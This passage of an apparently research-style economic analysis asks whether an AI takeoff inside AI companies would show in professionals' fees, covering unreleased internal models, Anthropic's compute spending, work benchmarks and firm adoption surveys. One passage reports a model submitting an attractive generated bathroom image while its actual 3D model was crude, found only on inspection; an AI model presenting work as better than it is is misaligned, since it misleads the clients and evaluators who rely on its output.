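Anthropic also sells one model with two different sets of safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, goes only to customers in trusted-access programmes. This restriction could easily delay a fall in security testers' fees, but it should not affect the price of drafting a lease or translating a document.

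Customers can fall further behind even if the lag between internal use and release never changes. At twice the old pace of progress, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic, a four-month lag leaves customers behind by what used to be eight months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it leaves them behind by what used to be more than three years of progress. So during a takeoff the labour market would react to models increasingly far behind the best ones, as in *AI 2027*.

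AI companies also run their models on a far larger scale than anybody else can. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as ordinary users do. His estimate is loose, but an accountant with a monthly subscription cannot run the same model on the scale available to the company that built it.

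### Why a company might not sell its best model

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. They were more divided on whether companies would publicly release models that can substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government intervention.

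These numbers are rough. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. In 2026 the companies sold some very capable models and kept others for themselves.

The most common argument for keeping a model internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling it would help competitors. In six interviews, participants worried about capabilities spreading to others. This can happen through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. One participant expected companies to keep their best models and distil them into cheaper ones for sale. Customers would then get part of the improvement, and translators or junior programmers might be affected by a model that nobody outside the company had used.

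Participants in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of chips. A chip used to answer customers' questions cannot run an experiment at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do $1 million worth of AI researchers' work. If that were right, a company would do better to sell that computing power only if it could earn more than $1 million from it.

### Where the chips go

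Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of that comparison. On 26 October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the prospectus that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to work out how Anthropic divides its spending on computing power. Some of the figures are estimates, and those for the share spent on customers are upper limits.

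| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Share for paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Share for free users, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Share for training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |
| Revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers | $1.14 | $6.84 |

The last row is revenue divided by the cost of serving customers. Revenue per dollar of computing power spent on customers rose about sixfold, yet the share of computing power that Anthropic devoted to them fell. Anthropic also disclosed that it didn't have enough chips to meet customer demand, so it could presumably have sold more. It apparently valued the extra research more than the extra sales. But $6.84 is an average, and the next dollar spent on customers may have brought in much less.

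Anthropic does not disclose how it decides what to keep for internal use and what to sell. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, so it has not yet had to publish comparable accounts.

The split matters for the earlier worry that a company might take chips away from customers in the middle of a takeoff and so raise the demand for human lawyers. In the first half of 2026, customers accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's spending on computing power. Moving all of that to research would have increased research computing power by at most about half, and would have cost Anthropic practically all its revenue. If research effort rose by the same proportion and λ were 0.6, progress would be less than 30% faster.

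A company might stop selling access to its AI if it believed it was weeks away from a decisive lead. But under ordinary competition, it seems more likely to keep selling and put most of its new chips into research. Anthropic's accounts suggest it has been doing this. Its spending to serve paying customers more than doubled in a year, while its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold.

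Customers could also lose access through higher prices. Todd notes that AI chip rents rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, after years of falling by around 30% a year. He argues that the price of computing power should move towards the value of the work AI can do with it. He estimates that a chip renting for $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so each costs about $0.20 an hour. If AI companies bid the rent up to $50 an hour, a law firm would pay $5 an hour for each AI worker. That is still far less than it pays a lawyer, so more expensive chips alone would probably not save many lawyers' jobs.

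### What the sales pay for

Field and colleagues' interviewees cited financial pressure more often than any other reason for a public release, mentioning it in ten interviews. A startup founder said that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that $11.6 billion of this came in between April and June, when Anthropic made its first operating profit. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that is an accounting charge that grew with the company's valuation.

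A run rate is the revenue a company would take in over a year at its recent pace. Anthropic's run rate was about $46 billion, based on the second-quarter revenue in its filed accounts. Reuters reported in August that the run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, but it relied on a single unnamed source.

The reports about OpenAI are weaker evidence. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Seven weeks earlier, press reports had put it at more than $40 billion. Growth of up to 75% in seven weeks would be extraordinary for a company of that size, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

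Anthropic needs rapidly growing sales, or investors who expect them, to pay for the chips it has already ordered. Its commitments total roughly $800 billion, some of them conditional. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest deals alone will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the second-quarter run rate.

This is a good argument that a company must sell capable models in the years before a takeoff, but it is less convincing about the takeoff itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. That would cover those five deals for about 15 months, while the fast phase of a software-only takeoff might last only 3 to 12 months. A company with that much cash and its chips already installed could go without customers for that long. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement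 Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve this. On that reading, Anthropic sells AI to law firms partly to pay for automating AI research.

### What companies have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that mention internal use. It requires the largest developers to send a state agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It does not require them to report how much of their research is done by AI or how quickly their models are improving.

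To fill such gaps, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. These reports could reveal the start of a takeoff months before any fee did, and they would cover models that companies never release.

For now, outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe these disclosures as sporadic, with each company using its own measures. For example, Anthropic publishes the share of research that Claude leads, while OpenAI counts agent workdays, so these figures can't show which company has automated more. The Apollo researchers propose that a US government standards body set a minimum standard that every leading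 developer would have to meet.

The timing of the checks is another problem. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the usual practice as assessing the risks of a single model when its developer releases it, which would miss a model that stays inside the company. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising. Anthropic already publishes something similar in its risk reports, and the public learned of Model 2 through these reports in August, within weeks of the end of its training.

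Apollo's proposal would let companies report directly to the government, publish the information in their safety reports, or do both. If they reported only to the government, officials could learn of an acceleration while lawyers, translators and their clients still had to guess whether one was happening.

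## Task tests: are the skills automated first the ones clients buy?

Even if AI companies sold every model the day they finished training it, the timing of any change in fees would depend partly on how closely the work inside an AI company resembles the work clients pay for.

### What AI researchers do

Economists usually study automation by splitting jobs into tasks. Their standard source for the United States is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations. The entry closest to AI research is "computer and information research scientist". The first task listed there, to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

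Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers operations, including watching a training run for signs of trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping a model available to its users.

Hardly anyone outside the technology industry buys this work. Other tasks are closer to what outside clients pay for, such as writing a memo that sums up the main findings, which is much of what a consultant sells. But Epoch AI points out that automated researchers may not need memos, since they might communicate in other ways. A takeoff could therefore happen without one of the skills that outside clients would most like to buy.

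Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction; at 4, it does most of the task while a person supervises; and at 5, it needs almost no human help. Epoch AI says the ratings are quite subjective. Anthropic grades its own research on a scale with the same levels. Pistillo and colleagues report that over 90% of that work is now at level 3 or above, and the 26% that Claude "leads" corresponds to level 4.

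According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies first automate carrying out research, then reviewing it, and finally deciding what to study and what to approve. People still make most of those decisions, which slows down the rest of the work. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

Work at a law firm has the same three layers. An associate drafts a contract, a partner checks it, and the partner advises the client on whether to sign. If AI takes over work outside the AI companies in the same order, it will automate the drafting first, but much of the client's bill pays for the checking and the advice.

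### Why AI research comes early

Chan and colleagues give clear measures of success as one reason AI research would be automated early. That reason matters more as human writing runs out. They note that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Recent gains in mathematics and coding have depended heavily on reinforcement learning instead.

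Learning by trial and error needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. An AI agent that changes some training code and times a ten-minute run can test 144 changes in a day and know which of them helped. A tax adviser may not hear about a mistake until the tax office questions the return two years later, and the tax office never questions most returns, so a model learning to give tax advice this way would get slow and sparse feedback.

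AI companies also have the records to learn from, since they own every version of their code and the result of every experiment. A law firm's comparable records are confidential and belong partly to its clients.

Even so, AI research is not yet easy for AI. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

### How small the research workforce is

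Chan and colleagues say that the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2024, heavily rounded, show how many Americans do other kinds of cognitive work:

| Group | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | thousands |
| Interpreters and translators | 75,000 |
| Lawyers | 860,000 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1.6 million |
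| Programmers, software developers and testers | 2 million |
| Customer-service representatives | 2.8 million |

If there were 10,000 researchers, there would be about one for every 700 people in the other five groups. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. Even if the 10,000 researchers earned $1 million each, their pay would be only 0.3% of that, so AI could take over all of their work without visibly affecting average wages.

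Larger occupations also take more chips to replace. If Todd's estimate of about ten AI workers per chip holds for translation, 7,500 chips could do the work of every translator in the United States. Customer service would need 280,000. A company short of chips could therefore have a large effect on the translation market and little effect on customer service, provided the model was good enough and firms adopted it.

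### Three tests on paid work

*GDPval* covers the best-paid knowledge occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and sometimes several weeks. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, and OpenAI usually counts ties as well. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one task, in which the model has to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles.

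In the first round of GDPval, in 2025, experts usually preferred software development work by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to a professional's, but no model beat people in every job. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 70% of comparisons. The company has since moved to a longer version, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about eleven weeks earlier.

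Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI models on work that clients bought. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 passed 38 projects out of 240, so chance could move its score by four or five points either way. Some of the improvement came from the set-up. The first models could spend $30 on each project, but Fable 5 could spend $150, and a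 second AI agent criticised its drafts until it approved them. The leaderboard leaves out the models released in the autumn, so the best score today is probably higher.

The newest test is *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It covers eleven fields that the firm expects to bring in the first trillion dollars of AI revenue, including law, finance, software engineering and recursive self-improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (Tamindir, 2026) reports that every model scored zero in law, and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Since all fields count equally, Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 15% in the other nine.

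This is weaker evidence than it looks that models are worse at what clients buy than at what AI companies need. The test has 206 tasks, or about 19 in each field, so a model that could do one legal task in twenty might easily score zero on the legal tasks. Safety filters also held some models back in three fields. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, and they have a commercial interest in showing how much the models still have to learn.

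### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals about 70% of the time on GDPval, but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Both tests measure whether a model is as good as a professional, so the gap must come mostly from differences in the work they include.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio, data | long projects in eleven specialised fields |
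| What the model receives | a detailed task with the facts it needs | a client's brief and files | a simulated workplace it has to search |
| Score reported | about 70% for GPT-5.2 | 15.8% for Fable 5 | 12% for Opus 5.5 |

The biggest difference is probably how much of the job the test's designers have already done. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx assignment about a fund buying a majority stake in a snack company, where the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. In the original *GDPval*, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* adds that real freelance briefs don't fully specify the work, so a model can lose marks by guessing wrong about what the client wanted.

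The format of the work also matters. Language models produce text easily, but many of the Upwork projects require a working 3D model or an animated advertisement. A low score on the Remote Labor Index therefore gives little reassurance to a lawyer who wonders how soon AI might draft her contracts. The low scores in GDPx are more relevant to her, because searching through thousands of files is a large part of legal work.

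Project length doesn't explain most of the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished some coding and digital art projects that take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. So long projects don't necessarily protect an occupation from automation.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed *GDPval*, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test before GDPx existed. They expect higher scores on such tests to go along with greater usefulness in practice, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

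A score of 16% need not mean lower hourly rates for freelancers, as long as people remain the marginal suppliers. But the successes on the Remote Labor Index were concentrated in a few areas, such as logos, sound effects and report writing, so a logo designer could face an AI competitor on nearly every job while an architect faced none. AI is also not always very cheap. Fable 5's limit of $150 is three-quarters of the price of the median project, not counting the time the client spends checking the result.

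### What the tests leave out

The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, which rules out customer service and tutoring. It also excludes work whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. All three tests score a finished product, and none requires the model to win the client, answer her calls or deal with a dispute a year later.

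Clients often don't know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, describes a woman who has moved out of her condo and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break worth up to $250,000, but did not mention that she would lose it if she sold after about the end of August 2027. Surge AI sells training data and so has a reason to publish failures, but accountants would recognise this mistake.

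Clients also pay for somebody to be responsible. Suppose an AI's contract review is one percentage point more likely than a lawyer's to miss a clause that would cost the client $200,000. The lawyer's review is then worth up to $2,000 more to the client, even if the two documents look the same. The lawyer's insurance increases the difference, because the client can recover some of the loss.

Checking the AI's work oneself takes effort. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Clients who relied on such a judge would accept a lot of bad work.

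AI companies avoid most of these problems in their own research. The files are already on their servers, the work is for a colleague who knows what the experiment is for, and a failed experiment usually wastes some computing time but doesn't lead to a lawsuit. A software-only takeoff can therefore do without most of the parts of a service that the tests omit.

### Why clients might notice anyway

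A good counterargument is that programming is itself a large market. About 2 million Americans write or test software for a living, and AI companies have worked harder on coding than on almost any other skill because it speeds up their own research. A model that can rewrite training code can probably also build an online shop. If this lowered the price of human programming, the automation of a takeoff's most important skill would already be visible in a market outside the AI companies.

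The reply also relies on models being general. Reading long documents, following instructions, using other software and noticing one's own mistakes are useful to both researchers and accountants. A July issue of Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussed both Fable 5's ability to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on AI chips, and the jump in the Remote Labor Index. The best score on the index rose about sixfold in under a year, even though the index contains a lot of architecture, video and audio work, which AI researchers seldom need.

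Lastly, AI companies train their models for office work, mostly in post-training, the stage after pretraining. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow professional templates for slides, spreadsheets and documents, and also made a version for lawyers. OpenAI says the general model passed a legal test, in which an invented citation scores zero, more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The model came out two weeks after GDPx, so the zeros in law may already be out of date. However, OpenAI chose which results to announce, and a model that doubles a low pass rate can still fail most of the time.

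The argument from programming is the strongest of these because it doesn't require skills to transfer between fields. The argument from general skills is partly right, but Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is evidence against it. Model 2 was far better than Mythos 5 at substituting for the company's researchers but only about a month ahead on a general index. A company can evidently improve research skills much faster than other skills if it wants to.

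Post-training makes it likely that AI will affect office work at some point, but the timing depends on the AI company's choices. The company has to pay lawyers and accountants for examples, which they write at human speed. In a fast takeoff, it could postpone that work for six months to concentrate on research. The reply is therefore more convincing about the years before the onset than about the takeoff itself.

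### Which occupations would move first

An occupation should be affected early if its work is digital and easy to check, buyers pay for small separate jobs, and mistakes do little harm. Similarity to AI research should also matter, but it isn't necessary, as translation shows. Researchers at Google designed the transformer with translation in mind, and language models have translated well for years without any help from automated AI research.

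Freelance markets fit this description best. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count of over 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025, in which postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the whole platform has been shrinking, so AI probably didn't cause all of the decline. In PYMNTS's survey *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* (September 2026), 28.7% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply.

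The order below is a judgement from the tests and from the nature of each job, and neighbouring rows could easily change places.

| Order | Occupation | Why it should move then | What an early fall in price would suggest about a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freelance translators and writers of routine text | small jobs, cheap mistakes, skills that models gained long ago | very little |
| 2 | Freelance and junior programmers | computers can check much of the work, and AI companies need the same skill | more than any other row, though the skill may arrive years before the onset |
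| 3 | Customer-service staff | recorded and repetitive work, but with live contact and large contracts | little |
| 4 | Analysts, bookkeepers and preparers of simple tax returns | digital work, but spread over messy private files | something, since it would show that models can handle long projects |
| 5 | Business lawyers and tax advisers | expensive mistakes, and clients who don't know what to ask | something, but it would probably come late |
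| 6 | Auditors who sign accounts, and courtroom lawyers | personal responsibility, physical presence, and laws that require a licensed person | probably too late to be a warning |

Customer service is the hardest job to place in the ranking. None of the three tests measures a long conversation with an angry customer, but companies have recordings of millions of these conversations and can see whether the same person calls again the next day. That makes the work easier to check than most legal advice. If a company trained a model on those recordings, customer-service staff could move up to second place, ahead of programmers, even if the speed of AI research did not change.

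## Surveys and usage data on adoption by firms

Translators and freelance programmers may rank as the most exposed to AI, but they lose no work to a new model until clients or employers start using it. Estimates from 2026 of the share of firms using AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mostly because they count different things.

### The Census Bureau's count

The best American source is a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a group of 1.2 million, so each business gets the survey once every twelve weeks.

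Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the first reading was 17.3%. Nearly all of that jump must have come from the wording. For example, a law firm that used AI only to write job advertisements could have truthfully answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

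The new series has risen steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, the last reading before the question's wording changed. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A sudden change in the next few readings may therefore reflect only confusion about the new name.

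The share of American firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 17.3% to 24.6%, in just under eleven months. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach half in about three years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, it will reach half in a little under two. During a fast phase of 3 to 12 months, the share would rise by only 2 to 8 points at the recent pace.

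METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, and the Bureau changed the wording of its question a month later, so the series can't show whether firms also began adopting AI faster. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the old measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The new one has grown by roughly 50% a year. The lower rate isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the two questions are not comparable and percentage growth usually falls as a technology spreads.

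The Bureau also asks firms about their plans, and the answers have become fairly good forecasts. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared these plans with firms' later use of AI. In late 2023, firms' use of AI grew about half as much over six months as they had expected. But in the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Planned use might give an observer about half a year's notice of a rise in adoption by firms, but not of changes inside the AI companies.

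### Why the shares differ so much

Part of the gap arises because some surveys count firms and others count people. If a town has nine one-person shops and a software company with 91 employees, and only the software company uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use AI, but that 10% employs 91% of its workers. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Surveys of workers give a higher figure still. Allen reports that about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025, some of them presumably without their employer's knowledge.

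Survey results also depend on who answers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. Over a third of its respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

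Payment records don't depend on how people understand a survey question. Ramp, a corporate-card company, reports in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that 46.6% of businesses in its data were using AI in January 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half were paying for AI by September, apparently based on the same data. Ramp argues that the Bureau's old question made adoption look far too low, and the jump in November 2025 suggests it was right. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and a firm with one employee's chatbot subscription counts as much as a firm that runs its accounts department on agents.

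| Who or what counts | Period | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, any business function | autumn 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same question, firms weighted by employment | winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | average of six rounds to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
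| Businesses in a card company's data | January 2026 | 46.6% | Ramp |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Organisations with regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

Adoption rates in Europe and other rich countries are similar to the Census figures. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) reports that 20% of firms with ten or more employees across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used AI in 2025, compared with 52% of firms with 250 or more. Tilo's *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (2026) adds that adoption growth slowed that year in several sectors, including professional, scientific and technical services, which includes law and accounting firms.

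These shares don't measure how much work AI does. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its small-business programme and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if each of those hours saved another hour, a forty-hour week would shorten by less than 4%. An accountant's pay depends on how much of her work AI takes over, so the 1.5 hours a week is more relevant to her than the 69% share.

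### From more use to cheaper work

Nine in ten of those executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or their individual gains don't carry through to the firm's results.

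Software is the best place to look because developers leave a detailed record of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they go in. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

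The increase took ten months. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used the tools, and doubled after about nine months of use. He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times, because some of the growth happened across the whole company at once. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues regard the case as closer to an upper bound than to a typical firm, since the company was keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it.

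The company also had a limited number of reviewers for the extra code. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about faults that might take years to cause trouble.

Pull request counts also don't measure how much software reaches customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. Together, the three generations raised commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%.

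The weak links here are reviewing, testing and launching, which people still have to do. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between code and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's work. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, if C is the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, output is

Y = (½·C^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

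The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. With the same human effort, output rises by 24% if the firm has 2.8 times as much code, and by 26% if it has unlimited code. So better coding models would add almost nothing to this firm's output until they could also do the reviewing and launching.

This difference affects prices. A software company that produced 2.8 times as much with the same staff could cut its labor cost per product by 64%. If it releases only 30% more, it saves 23%, and it has to pay for the AI out of that saving. At He and colleagues' company, the monthly bill for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Lower costs also lead to lower prices only if competitors force the firm to pass on the savings.

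Demirer and colleagues also found that developers published more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but that people did not use new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch. The additional apps may be bad, or users may not have found them yet. They warn that their data exclude software that companies write for themselves.

That omission may be important, because some firms now use AI instead of buying a service. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents reported that their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build it with AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small businesses using AI frequently think it saves them the equivalent of 16% of their revenue in outside help, which would include bookkeepers and designers. This is very hard to believe as an average, since many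 small firms don't spend that much on outside help. But if even a small part of it is right, demand for bookkeepers is falling, and a survey of their rates would not show it, at least until the remaining bookkeepers start competing for clients.

### The speed of organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect adoption to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate the invention of new AI methods from the building of products and from adoption, and argue that adoption can happen no faster than people, firms and institutions can change. Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came almost forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned the whole factory around small motors and trained and organised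 workers differently.

They also reject the claim that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer. About 40% of American adults had used it by 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 1.5 hours a week in Yotzov and colleagues' survey is 3.75% of a forty-hour week, just above that range.

The software company's experience resembles that of the factories on a smaller scale. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022. In older projects the rise was 12%, which He and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A law firm with thirty years of files and habits probably resembles the older projects. But the change took ten months at the software company, compared with forty years in the factories, and AI now writes about 90% of the company's pull requests.

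The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI, unlike electricity, could learn how a workplace operates. A firm can take on a remote contractor without reorganizing, by giving him a login and a first task. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AI agents that firms could take on in the same way, as "drop-in" remote workers. He expected these agents to arrive before firms had finished the tedious work of integrating weaker models, so that the economic effect would come in something of a jump. Contractors' fees could then stay flat for years and change abruptly after one model release.

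The barriers firms report give this only partial support. Tilo lists a lack of expertise, the cost of AI, difficulty connecting it to existing systems, data protection worries, and legal uncertainty. A capable enough agent could supply its own expertise and connect itself to existing systems, but it could not change a law that stops a tax adviser from sharing clients' files with it.

Small firms should offer the clearest test because they have the most to gain from an agent that behaves like an employee. They have little to reorganise and can't afford the specialists that large firms hire to install AI. In McKinsey's survey, the share of organisations using agents beyond trials in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among those with over $1 billion in revenue and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. This suggests that agents still need the kind of installation only large firms can easily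 pay for, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. But it is weak evidence about the next generation of agents, since the best agent in the Remote Labor Index was still failing five out of six projects in July.

One hint in the other direction is that, in Willison's chart of the Census data, firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with five to nine, at 23.3% against 21.1%. One possible reason is that a sole practitioner can change how she works in an afternoon without asking anyone. But the gap is only about two points, and it may partly reflect the kinds of work very small firms do.

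Employers' staffing decisions don't yet show a jump either. The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 2026, and Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* (2026) reports that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those not using it.

If the jump Aschenbrenner describes happened, existing surveys might be slow to show it. McKinsey asks about agents once a year. The Census Bureau publishes results every two weeks, but its main question does not distinguish between a firm that uses a chatbot for emails and one that has replaced its bookkeeper with AI, so the figure would not change if a firm moved from one to the other.

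## Records of price-setting, contracts and licensing

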